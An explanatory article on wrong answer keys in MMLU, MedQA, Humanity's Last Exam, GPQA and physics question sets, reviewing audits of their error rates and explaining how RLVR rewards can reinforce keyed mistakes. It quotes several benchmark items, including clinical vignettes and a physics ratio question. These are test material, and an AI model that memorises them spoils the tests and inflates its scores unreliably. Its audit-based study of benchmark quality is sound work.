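# Wrong answer keys in medical, science and law question sets, and what reinforcement learning does with them

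## How does an answer key become a training reward, and how can it be wrong?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a question, a program checks the final answer, and the result of the check is the reward. The program can check a coding task by running the code, but for an exam question in medicine, science or law it can usually only compare the model's answer with the answer key, which is the answer the dataset records as correct. Some of those keys are wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the program rewards it, and training can make the model more likely to give that answer again.

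### One training step

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. One of its examples can illustrate the procedure. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. The options are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) lupus, (C) tuberculosis and (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer key lists A as correct.

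Suppose a model in training makes eight rollouts on this question, and five end in A and three in D. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the final letter, and the eight differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program extracts each final letter and compares it with the key. The five that match earn a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the five slightly more likely and the three slightly less likely. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the adjustment for each rollout depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average, here 5/8. Training repeats this process on thousands of other questions.

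Now suppose the recorded key is D. The three syphilis rollouts earn 1, the five chlamydia rollouts earn 0, and the update reinforces the wrong diagnosis and whatever reasoning led to it. The program cannot detect the error because it only compares two letters. "Verifiable" in RLVR means that a program can check whether the letters match. The key's accuracy depends on whoever set it before training began.

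Developers in expert fields accept this because the alternatives are harder or more expensive. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave language models medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Scoring with the options only required comparing letters, but without them correct answers were worded in too many ways for a program to match, so a second language model had to judge them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which concerns training by imitation of worked answers and not RLVR, uses only the multiple-choice part of the bar exam because grading essays would take more human graders than the project could afford. Writing new keys is also expensive. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) note that a physician may have to read a whole chart to produce one, and that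 developers increasingly reuse test-set labels as training rewards. Reusing an exam's key saves the expense of writing a new one, but any mistakes in the key carry over into the reward.

### Where the questions and keys come from

Several of the best-known datasets began as tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from virology to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it as a test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and deliberately supplied no large training set. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Most of the questions came from documents or websites that put questions and answers on separate pages, so somebody had to pair each answer with its question.

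MedQA's English part has 12,723 questions, of which 10,178 are for training and 1,273 for the final test. Jin and colleagues took the questions, both real and mock, from three websites that help students prepare for the US licensing exam (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio). To stay within fair use, they deleted one wrong option at random from each question and shuffled the remaining options.

MedMCQA is much larger, with 193,155 questions from real and practice Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, put the real exam questions in the development and test sets. The 182,822 training questions all come from mock tests and online test series, which the team gathered from open websites and books, so a model trained on MedMCQA learns from the less official keys. The team removed duplicates, malformed questions and any that depended on an image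 or a table, and ran the text through a grammar checker, but none of the cleaning steps they list has a doctor answer the questions again. The real exam questions date from 1991 to 2022, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models. The keys to the test set are not public, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on the development set.

The two science sets that come up most are GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, both built as tests. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that for a question to be included in GPQA's harder "Diamond" subset of 198, two independent experts had to answer it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts had to get it wrong. The first condition also checks the key, since two people other than the question's writer must have reached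 the same answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a weaker safeguard. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly a thousand contributors, who also supplied the answers and explanations. A question went to human review only if leading models failed it. This filter favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as having failed. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues knew of this gap, and after the release they ran a public search for errors and systematic audits of the questions and keys. They also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public one.

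Most MedCalc-Bench questions call for a number instead of a letter. Each item pairs a patient note with a request for a clinical quantity or risk score. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (*MedCalc-Bench*, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to find notes that suited each of 55 medical calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values each calculator needs. Medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values, and a template for each calculator then computed the answer. The paper lists 1,047 items for testing, and the release that Ye and colleagues examined has 10,053 more for training. The answer keys therefore rest partly on a language model's reading of the notes, and no examination board reviewed them. Later audits found many of the keys faulty, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release.

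Legal sets draw on the Multistate Bar Examination, a 200-question multiple-choice exam for prospective lawyers in the United States. Bar Exam QA, which *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) introduces, combines past exams released by the National Conference of Bar Examiners with practice exams from a 2013 workbook by the exam-preparation company Barbri. It was first built to test whether a system can find the legal passage that supports an answer. The past exams date from 1972 to 1998, according to *EvidenceRL* (2026), which uses the set to evaluate legal reasoning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of large models, also uses 608 bar questions from the same examiners as a test. Training material is scarcer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fewer than 5,000 multistate bar questions were available in total, though they collected about 2,000 extra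 law questions to fine-tune a small model.

### Kinds of flawed item

A flawed item is any question that a program cannot mark fairly. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts go through 5,700 MMLU questions and sort the faults by type. Their scheme, with outdated answers set apart as a type of their own, gives five kinds:

- A wrong key names an answer that is not the correct one. In the simplest case the original source gives B and MMLU records C.
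- Missing information leaves a question with no way to an answer. One econometrics question in MMLU refers to "the VAR model of equation 16", and there is no equation 16. In medicine the missing piece may be a scan, or a laboratory value that a risk score requires.
- A question can have no correct option. This may happen when somebody cuts five options down to four and removes the right one. In some of MMLU's chemistry questions, faulty copying turned part of the question into option A and pushed option D off the end.
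- Several options can be correct, for instance when one is a synonym of another. An MMLU logic question counts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the brackets make no difference.
- An outdated answer was correct when the examiner wrote it. A bar question on evidence from 1972 is older than the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, and its key may not have survived them.

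These faults affect the reward in different ways. If no option is correct, the key's answer is wrong, and the program rewards only wrong answers to that question. If two options are correct, the program rewards one and penalises the other. If the question's figure is missing, the program may reward a lucky guess.

The kinds of error listed are not sharply separated. Some contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote questions that ask for the most plausible of the options offered, and a reviewer who expects a strictly correct option could report that there is none. Bar questions can also have several plausible options, only one of which counts as correct. Gema and colleagues found that MMLU's law questions are based on US law without specifying it, so whether some keys are right depends on which jurisdiction the reader assumes.

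It can also be hard to tell a wrong key from a difficult question. Nananukul and Kejriwal report a case about a man with blood in his stool after a night of drinking and vomiting. The key is C, and all twelve models in their main comparison chose B. This suggests the key may be wrong, but no clinician ruled on it, and models that learned from the same web pages can share a mistake. The researchers therefore list such questions as needing review rather than as errors.

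### A wrong key is different from a marking fault

A correct answer can also lose its reward even when the key is right. The program may fail to find the final letter in a long response, or it may reject "1/2" because the key has "0.5". Phan and colleagues used a language model as marker partly to handle such equivalent forms. Marking can also be too lenient. For most of its formula-based questions, MedCalc-Bench accepts any number within 5% of the key, so if the true value is 100, a model that used the wrong formula and got 96 is marked correct.

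One way to separate the two faults is to ask whether a careful human marker with the same key would give the correct answer its point. If so, the fault lies in the comparison, and better software will fix it. If not, the key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked an outside expert, a veterinarian, to review 50 of their judge model's verdicts. The expert agreed with 49 of them but flagged two of the answer keys, so a verdict could apply the key correctly even when the key itself was doubtful. The discussion from here on covers only wrong keys and the other flawed items.

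MedCalc-Bench uses scripts both to generate the recorded answers and to mark the model's answers. The key is wrong if a script departs from the published scoring rule when it generates the recorded answer, whereas a script that misreads the model's answer causes a marking fault.

### The same error in a test and in training

In a test, a wrong key makes the scores inaccurate. A model that answers correctly loses a point, and one that happens to make the same mistake as the key gains one. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that when every model is marked wrong on the question, all the scores drop equally and the ranking doesn't change. When only some models agree with the key, the ranking can change, as Gema and colleagues found in the MMLU subjects with the most errors. The wrong key doesn't change the models themselves, so anyone who has kept their answers can correct the key and rescore them.

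In training, an error in the answer key changes the model. Correcting the dataset afterwards does not undo the updates, so the developer has to train again or try to train the mistake away. The error may also affect the model's answers to other questions. A typo that turns B into C contains no pattern that applies elsewhere. Systematic errors are more worrying because they follow a pattern a model could learn. If a faulty script miscalculates the same risk score for hundreds of patients, using the script's faulty rule is the most consistent way to earn the reward.

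In one respect, a wrong key does less harm in training than in a test, because it can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes gives. If none of the eight rollouts in the urination case had ended in D, a key of D would have given them all a reward of 0, and the algorithm would not have favored any of them. In a test, the model would still have lost a point because of that key.

Errors in training data can also be hard to detect when the test data contains the same errors. The training and test keys in MedCalc-Bench come from the same kind of pipeline, so a model that learns the pipeline's mistakes in training may be marked correct for repeating them in the test. Its score can then rise even as its medical answers become less accurate. Ye and colleagues trained models on the original keys and on recomputed ones, then compared the results on cases that physicians had worked out themselves.

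## How often are the keys wrong in MMLU and in science question sets?

The error rates that auditors report range from about one wrong key in 70 questions for MMLU as a whole to more than one flawed question in three for some sets of research-level physics questions. Part of this range reflects real differences between the sets, and the rest comes from what each team counted as an error and which questions it checked.

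### The first systematic count

In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained and the blogger Daniel Erenrich each drew attention to mistakes in MMLU, but nobody measured how common they were until Gema and colleagues did in 2024. They drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 of the 14,042 questions in the full test set, and published the results as MMLU-Redux.

The paper's authors did the annotation themselves. They checked first whether a question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether that option matched the key. They searched the web for the exact wording. If they found the original, they compared its answer with MMLU's and decided whether to accept it. If they didn't, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on the websites of governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization. They labeled a question "expert"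 if they still couldn't settle it. This procedure should catch copying mistakes well. It is weaker where the source itself is wrong or out of date, because an annotator from outside the specialty may have no reason to doubt a textbook.

Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed, weighting each subject by its size. Of all questions, 2.47% are unclear, 1.54% have several correct options, 1.42% have a wrong key, 0.62% have no correct option and 0.44% have unclear options. Applied to the whole test set, these rates give about 910 flawed questions, of which about 200 have a wrong key.

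About 2% of MMLU's questions have a wrong key or no correct option, so a developer who trained on them would reward only wrong answers. Quoting 6.49% as MMLU's noise rate overstates it about threefold.

### What one average hides

The annotators found 107 wrong keys in the 5,700 questions, and 54 of them were in two subjects, virology and college chemistry. They found none in 29 of the 57 subjects. The counts below come from the 100-question samples for subjects close to medicine, science and law.

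| Subject | Flawed items per 100 | Wrong keys per 100 | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | Wrong key |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | Wrong key |
| High school chemistry | 1 | 0 | Unclear question |
| High school physics | 3 | 2 | Wrong key |
| College physics | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | Several correct options |
| International law | 5 | 2 | Several correct options |
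| Jurisprudence | 1 | 0 | Unclear options |
| College medicine | 4 | 1 | Unclear question |
| Anatomy | 1 | 1 | Wrong key |
| Clinical knowledge | 1 | 0 | Unclear question |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 | Unclear question |
| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 | None found |

Virology is the worst subject by a wide margin. Besides the 33 wrong keys, the sample had 14 unclear questions, two with unclear options, four with no correct option and four with several. Many of the wrong keys are for easy questions, such as one that asks for the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect that somebody garbled the answers while extracting them from the source, which in most cases was the textbook *Human Virology*. If they are right, the errors don't reflect a medical misconception that a model could learn and apply elsewhere.

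College chemistry had similar problems. Some questions were garbled in copying, and some keys differed from the source's answer for no reason anyone could trace. High school chemistry had one unclear question and no wrong keys, so even chemistry is too broad a category for a single error rate.

In professional law, by contrast, 11 of the 18 flawed items have more than one defensible answer, and only two have a wrong key. Law is the largest subject, with 1,534 questions, so it accounts for about 276 of the estimated 910 flawed items in MMLU, but only about 30 of the wrong keys. Training on the flawed law items would mostly penalise acceptable answers, rather than reward false ones as the virology items would.

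The medical subjects other than virology appear to have almost no wrong keys. This result calls for some caution because the annotators mainly checked keys against published sources, and a sample of 100 is small. Two wrong keys in 100 law questions are consistent with a true rate between a fraction of a percent and about 7%, and a sample with no wrong keys is consistent with a rate as high as about 3%.

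Three of the annotators independently labelled five of the worst subjects, and their agreement varied by subject. It was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa on whether an item was flawed at all was 0.95 for college chemistry and 1.0 for formal logic, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. The 57% figure for virology is therefore less firm than the 25% figure for chemistry.

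Gema and colleagues also found that models matched the key on flawed questions in law and formal logic about as often as on sound ones, or more often. They took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU, but the counts only partly support that inference. Nine of the 13 flawed questions in formal logic have several correct options, and the flawed law questions are similar. A simpler explanation is that models that reason well can choose the keyed option without having seen the question.

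### Later checks of MMLU

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with filtered and extended questions. Some of the original questions were re-annotated for it, but Gema and colleagues report that it still contains errors from MMLU. Global MMLU, another successor, re-examined part of MMLU for cultural bias, not wrong keys.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine benchmarks, including MMLU, for questions on which models' results form an odd pattern. Experts reviewed the questions with the oddest patterns and found up to 84% of them flawed.

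That figure applies only to the questions that experts reviewed. If they review 50 suspicious questions and find 42 flawed, the method has a precision of 84%, but we can't use that count to estimate how many of the thousands of unreviewed questions are flawed. Gema and colleagues' random sample is therefore still the better basis for an overall rate. Its weakness is that each check was shallow, and Truong and colleagues point out that reviewers can't find marking faults by reading the question and key.

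### Humanity's Last Exam: 29% or 18%?

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both FutureHouse's own literature agent, Crow, and independent experts. The literature supported about 50% of the answers, and the verdict on about 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

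Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, found lower rates. Before release, they had experts from US research universities audit 300 questions, used the results to find and remove similar weak questions elsewhere, and then audited a fresh sample of 300. The experts disagreed with 15.4% of the second sample. After FutureHouse's report, the team separately reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

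Most of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from the rule for settling disputes. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question and let the question's author answer their objections. When they counted a question as wrong if even one expert disagreed with its answer, their rate rose from 18% to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's interval. The samples also differ, since Phan and colleagues included health questions and FutureHouse used only biology and chemistry questions without images.

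The remaining disagreement is about what makes an answer wrong. FutureHouse asked whether published papers contradict the key. Phan and colleagues object that some contributors wrote questions from their own unpublished experiments, so no literature search can confirm the answers. They also describe cases where one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. These are fair reasons to want several reviewers.

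The 18% figure is still open to doubt. The rebuttal stage lets the person who wrote the question argue last, and a key that rests on one laboratory's unpublished result is hard for anyone else to check. Both organisations also had a stake, since one made the exam and the other made the agent that checked it. For these subjects, a range of 18% to 29% is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

### What HLE-Verified counted

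The largest audit of the exam is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project that covers all 2,500 public questions. The team judged each question's problem, recorded answer and worked solution separately. Outside experts gave a first verdict. Several models then attempted each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the key, and internal experts made the final decision.

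Only 668 questions (27%) passed without change. The team sent questions it thought repairable to two independent groups of experts, and revised 1,143 (46%). It left the other 689 (28%) as uncertain.

The share of the exam's answers that are wrong is lower than 73%, because many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which isn't used to mark a final answer. The uncertain group also partly reflects the project's scope. The team limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classed questions from fields with less settled standards of proof as uncertain.

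The team's own tests allow a better estimate. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on those whose problem or answer changed. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and both Claude models. So the revisers changed the problem or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, not counting any errors among the uncertain ones.

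The faults vary by subject. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the recorded answers invalid, and nearly all the answer faults they repaired in that field were incorrect answers rather than incomplete or badly formatted ones. They were undecided more often in physics, where they judged only 30% of the problem statements in the corresponding group valid and marked most of the others uncertain.

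One of their corrections replaced the molecular masses in a chemistry question, because no combination of molecules could satisfy it with the original, incorrect values. Another correction is debatable. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, because different routines on the chip produce slightly different numbers. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer, and a clearer question would have removed the dispute.

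### The physics re-grading

Physicists reported that the best models were very useful in their work, yet the models scored poorly on physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how many of the apparent failures were really the models' fault.

Humanity's Last Exam has 202 physics questions that need no image. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each, stopping as soon as the marker accepted an answer. It failed 98 questions on every attempt. Physics doctoral students reviewed those 98 and attributed eight failures to the model, four to the marker and 86 to the benchmark.

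The 86 "benchmark errors" include more than wrong keys. Ansari and colleagues count an error whenever the problem or the reference solution is defective, which includes ambiguity, inconsistent conditions and a missing assumption that a solver could not infer. Some of the errors are indisputable. For example, one question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key is −√2. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio cannot be negative either. The contributor's algebra was correct until the last line, which should have given 2 − √2.

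The 86 questions are 43% of all 202. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 104 questions on which the model's answer matched the key, and a model can match a wrong key. But the 43% may also be too high, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review along with each question, which could have biased them towards the model. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they chose different labels for 24. In 11 of those cases, one reviewer chose benchmark error and the other chose marking error. In the other 13, one of the two blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

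The same team examined five other physics collections, three of which draw on existing textbooks, exams and competitions. In samples of 100 questions each, the reviewers found at least 13 flawed items in PHYBench, 18 in UGPhysics and 26 in PRISM-Physics, again looking only at questions that the model had failed. The marking programs for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics also rejected correct answers written in another form, in 40 and 48 cases respectively. Faulty marking, rather than wrong keys, was therefore the main reason for the low original scores on those two sets.

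One UGPhysics item is a good example of a systematic error. The question is whether a particle on a spring, slowed by friction, can ever return to its resting position sooner with friction below the critical level than with critical friction. The key's answer is no, but with less friction the particle can get there sooner and swing past. Many students learn that critical damping is fastest, which is true only if the particle must not overshoot. Because the mistake follows from this common simplification, a model could learn it from one such question and repeat it on others.

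Specialists wrote the other two collections from scratch, and reviewers checked every question they took on, whether or not a model had failed it. They found flaws in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt. They had no access to CritPt's official answers, so the flaws they found there are in the problem statements, and the accuracy of the keys remains unknown. Many of those flaws were mild. GPT-5.6-Sol's answers matched the reviewers' own in more than 80% of attempts on the 56 questions before any were repaired. The protocol here was stricter in one way, since reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

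Gema and colleagues found no flaws in 100 college physics questions from MMLU, while UGPhysics, which also covers undergraduate physics, had at least 18 in 100. Multiple-choice options remove some ambiguity about what form an answer should take, but the audits also used different methods. The MMLU auditors mostly compared keys with sources, whereas the UGPhysics reviewers knew exactly where to look because a very strong model had already disagreed with the key. Some of MMLU's low rates might rise if its questions were checked the same way.

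### Why questions that models fail have more wrong keys

The high rates of wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam come partly from a rule that leading models had to fail a question before it went to human review. A short-answer question went forward only if every model's answer differed from the key. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model's answer matched the key, because that model might have guessed.

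Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to get past this check, and about 13,000 questions (19%) succeeded. If, as an illustration, 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong key, that would be 3,500 questions. Good models would be marked wrong on nearly all of them because their correct answers wouldn't match the key. If all 3,500 got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. The filter would have increased the share of wrong keys more than fivefold without contributors making any additional mistakes.

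In general, let *w* be the share of wrong keys among the submissions, *b* the chance that a question with a wrong key passes the filter, and *a* the chance that a question with a correct key passes. The share of wrong keys afterwards is

*wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*).

Filtering raises the share of wrong keys whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The share also rises as models improve, because they answer more of the sound questions correctly, which lowers *a* while *b* stays close to 1. If *w* were still 5% and only 1% of sound questions passed the filter, 84% of the remaining keys would be wrong.

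The real figures are more complicated. Some of the 70,000 attempts were presumably revised versions of the same question, and *b* is below 1 because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the contributor. Human reviewers also checked the questions that passed the filter, but the five-minute limit on checking a solution weakened their review.

The incentives also encouraged this. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, along with co-authorship of the paper. Contributors who made an honest mistake got no warning from the check, because when all the models disagreed with the key, the natural conclusion was that the question was hard. Ríos likewise attributes the high error rate to the rule for choosing questions.

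Ansari and colleagues' audit in effect repeated the same filter with a stronger model. The models of 2024 had already failed to answer the 202 physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol then answered about half of them. Of the questions it could not answer, 88% were flawed.

The filter also selects questions that are sound but very hard, which auditors as well as models can get wrong. Some of the alleged errors may therefore be correct answers that the reviewers could not follow. This possibility is the best argument for the slow procedure that Phan and colleagues prefer, with several experts and a reply from the author.

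### GPQA

GPQA's expert check helps to filter out questions with wrong keys. According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, specialists matched the key on 65% of questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Up to about a quarter of the questions might therefore have been faulty before selection, though some of the remaining mismatches were surely the specialists' own mistakes. The stricter expert check for the Diamond subset should have removed most of the faulty questions, although the requirement that most non-experts fail to match the key would, by itself, favour questions with wrong keys.

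The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are invalid, according to LabIndex. That would be about 16 of the 198 questions.

The best models' scores provide a rough cross-check. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results, as of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first with 95.45%, or nine misses. If 16 questions are invalid, the model must have given the keyed answer on at least seven of them. That is quite possible, because an ambiguous question can still have an obvious intended answer, the question may have been in the training data, and a capable model may be able to predict the examiner's mistake. A score above 95% therefore doesn't prove that fewer than 5% of the keys are wrong.

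### From test questions to training questions

All these audits examined questions that people assembled as tests, so their error rates do not apply directly to training sets. For a developer who trains on ordinary exam and textbook questions, MMLU and UGPhysics are closer comparisons than Humanity's Last Exam. But if the developer discards questions that a model already answers correctly, to use computing time on harder ones, most of the discarded keys will be sound, and wrong keys will make up a larger share of those that remain. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks could reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning, and they advise developers to expect some errors in their training data.

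In the table, "at least" marks the audits that reviewed only the questions a model had failed.

| Dataset | Sample | Auditor | Definition of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions, 100 per subject | Gema and colleagues | Any flawed item | 6.49% |
| MMLU | Same | Gema and colleagues | Wrong key only | 1.42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 321 text-only questions | FutureHouse | Published papers contradict the answer | 29% ± 3.7 points |
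| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Targeted subset | Phan and colleagues | Experts still disagree after review and the author's reply | About 18% |
| Same | Same | Phan and colleagues | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | 300 questions | Phan and colleagues | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | All 2,500 public questions | Zhai and colleagues | Problem, answer or worked solution needed revision | 46%, with a further 28% uncertain |
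| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 text-only questions, 98 reviewed | Ansari and colleagues | Defective problem or reference solution | At least 43% |
| PHYBench | 100 questions, 56 reviewed | Ansari and colleagues | Same | At least 13% |
| UGPhysics | 100 questions, 22 reviewed | Ansari and colleagues | Same | At least 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 questions, 74 reviewed | Ansari and colleagues | Same | At least 26% |
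| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 questions | Ansari and colleagues | Same | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions | Ansari and colleagues | Defective problem statement; official answers unavailable | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions in the set | Epoch AI, as reported by LabIndex | Invalid question | About 8% |

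## How often are the keys wrong in medical question sets?

*Medmarks* lets developers train a model on medical exam questions with little preparation. It supplies eight datasets with training questions and a reward function for each, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedCalc-Bench. As a demonstration, its team trained a small model for 330 steps on a mixture of three. The rewards are only as accurate as the answer keys. Doctors who checked MedQA's test questions agreed that about 3% of the keys were probably wrong. In MedCalc-Bench, whose keys come partly from a language model, the share is probably around a fifth or more.

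### Three doctors per question

Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, reported that Google's medical model Med-Gemini gave the keyed answer to 91.1% of MedQA's test questions. To find out how many of the misses were due to faulty questions, they had primary care physicians in the United States relabel all 1,273 questions. At least three physicians answered each question, judged the keyed answer and noted any missing information.

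The physicians unanimously found that 3.8% of the questions lacked information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, another 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% allowed several correct answers. Together these make up 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, of which about 37 probably have a wrong key.

The rate of wrong keys is twice that of MMLU as a whole, and higher than in most of MMLU's medical subjects. Some of the difference may come from how the keys were checked. MMLU's annotators mainly compared keys with published sources, whereas a doctor who works through a case may notice an outdated treatment that the source still recommends.

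### Why the voting rule matters so much

Saab and colleagues discarded 7.4% of the questions when they required unanimity, and up to 20.9% when they required only a majority.

Both figures come from bootstrapping, which here means drawing many random committees of three from the physicians who rated a question and averaging the committees' verdicts. Bootstrapping normally allows the same person to be drawn more than once, so a single objector can fill two of the three seats. When exactly three physicians rated a question, the chances are as follows:

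| Physicians who object | Chance of a unanimous objection | Chance of a majority objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

If all three physicians object, the choice between the unanimous and majority rules makes no difference. If only one does, the question adds almost nothing to the unanimous count but about a quarter of a question to the majority count. A dataset with many split votes will therefore look much worse under the majority rule.

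The physicians agreed 87.6% of the time on whether the key was right, compared with 94% on missing information and 94.6% on ambiguity. They disagreed about the key in roughly one case in eight, but unanimously judged it wrong on only one question in 34. Most of the questions that anyone objected to were therefore disputed, so the total number of wrong keys depends mainly on how the counting rule treats split votes.

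The unanimous figure is the safer estimate of wrong keys, because a split vote may only mean that the question is hard. But it probably misses some real errors, since all the raters were primary care physicians and only one of them might notice a mistake in a specialist field. The majority figure is better read as the share of questions on which competent doctors can disagree with the key.

Med-Gemini's scores suggest that it gave the keyed answer to most of the 94 questions that the physicians had unanimously rejected. Removing them raised its accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%. Its misses fell from about 113 to about 97, so it had missed only about 16 of the 94. Even if all 16 were among the 37 questions with wrong keys, it still gave the supposedly wrong answer on about 20 of the 37.

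This could be because the physicians were mistaken about some of them, or because the model had learned some of the exam writers' mistakes. Saab and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on MedQA's training questions, which come from the same three websites as the test questions. The model wrote explanations for the answers, and the team kept only those that ended in the keyed answer. Where a training key was wrong, the remaining explanations would all have supported the wrong answer.

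### Corrections that never reach the copy

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) examined the 63 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions that OpenAI's o1 missed. They looked up each one in its original question bank and found that 14 had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous in MedQA's version, and the question banks have since corrected them. These 26 questions account for 41% of o1's apparent errors.

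One of the ambiguous questions concerns a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. She is listless but has never turned blue, and she has a high-pitched heart murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone. The question asks which abnormality is associated with the cause of her symptoms:

- a deletion on chromosome 22 (22q11)
- a deletion of genes on chromosome 7
- exposure to lithium in the womb
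- her mother's drinking during pregnancy

The murmur suggests a hole between the lower chambers of the heart, which can occur in both DiGeorge syndrome (caused by the 22q11 deletion) and fetal alcohol syndrome. MedQA's text doesn't include anything that distinguishes the two syndromes.

The question bank has since added the sentence "Tetany is noted when taking the blood pressure." Tetany is a muscle spasm that low calcium can cause, and low calcium is typical of DiGeorge syndrome, so the question now has one best answer. MedQA still has the old text, and with that text, better medical reasoning would not help a model choose between the two diagnoses.

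Another correction changes what the doctor should do. A 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease has bacteria in her urine but no complaints, and her daughter says that she keeps losing things. In MedQA's version, her confusion could be new, which might mean she has a urinary infection that needs an antibiotic. In the revised question, she "continues to manifest symptoms" of her known dementia and has two positive urine cultures instead of one, so the right choice is no treatment.

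MedQA missed these corrections because it is a fixed file that its makers copied from the websites around 2020. The companies that run those sites have a reason to keep fixing their questions, since students pay to practise on them, but their edits do not change files downloaded years earlier, copies of those files or datasets built from them. Saab and colleagues, for example, made two new training sets by adding explanations to MedQA's questions. For a correction to reach a model trained on those sets, somebody would have to notice it on the website, change MedQA and regenerate the explanations. Liu and colleagues therefore fault the failure to pass on corrections, not the question banks.

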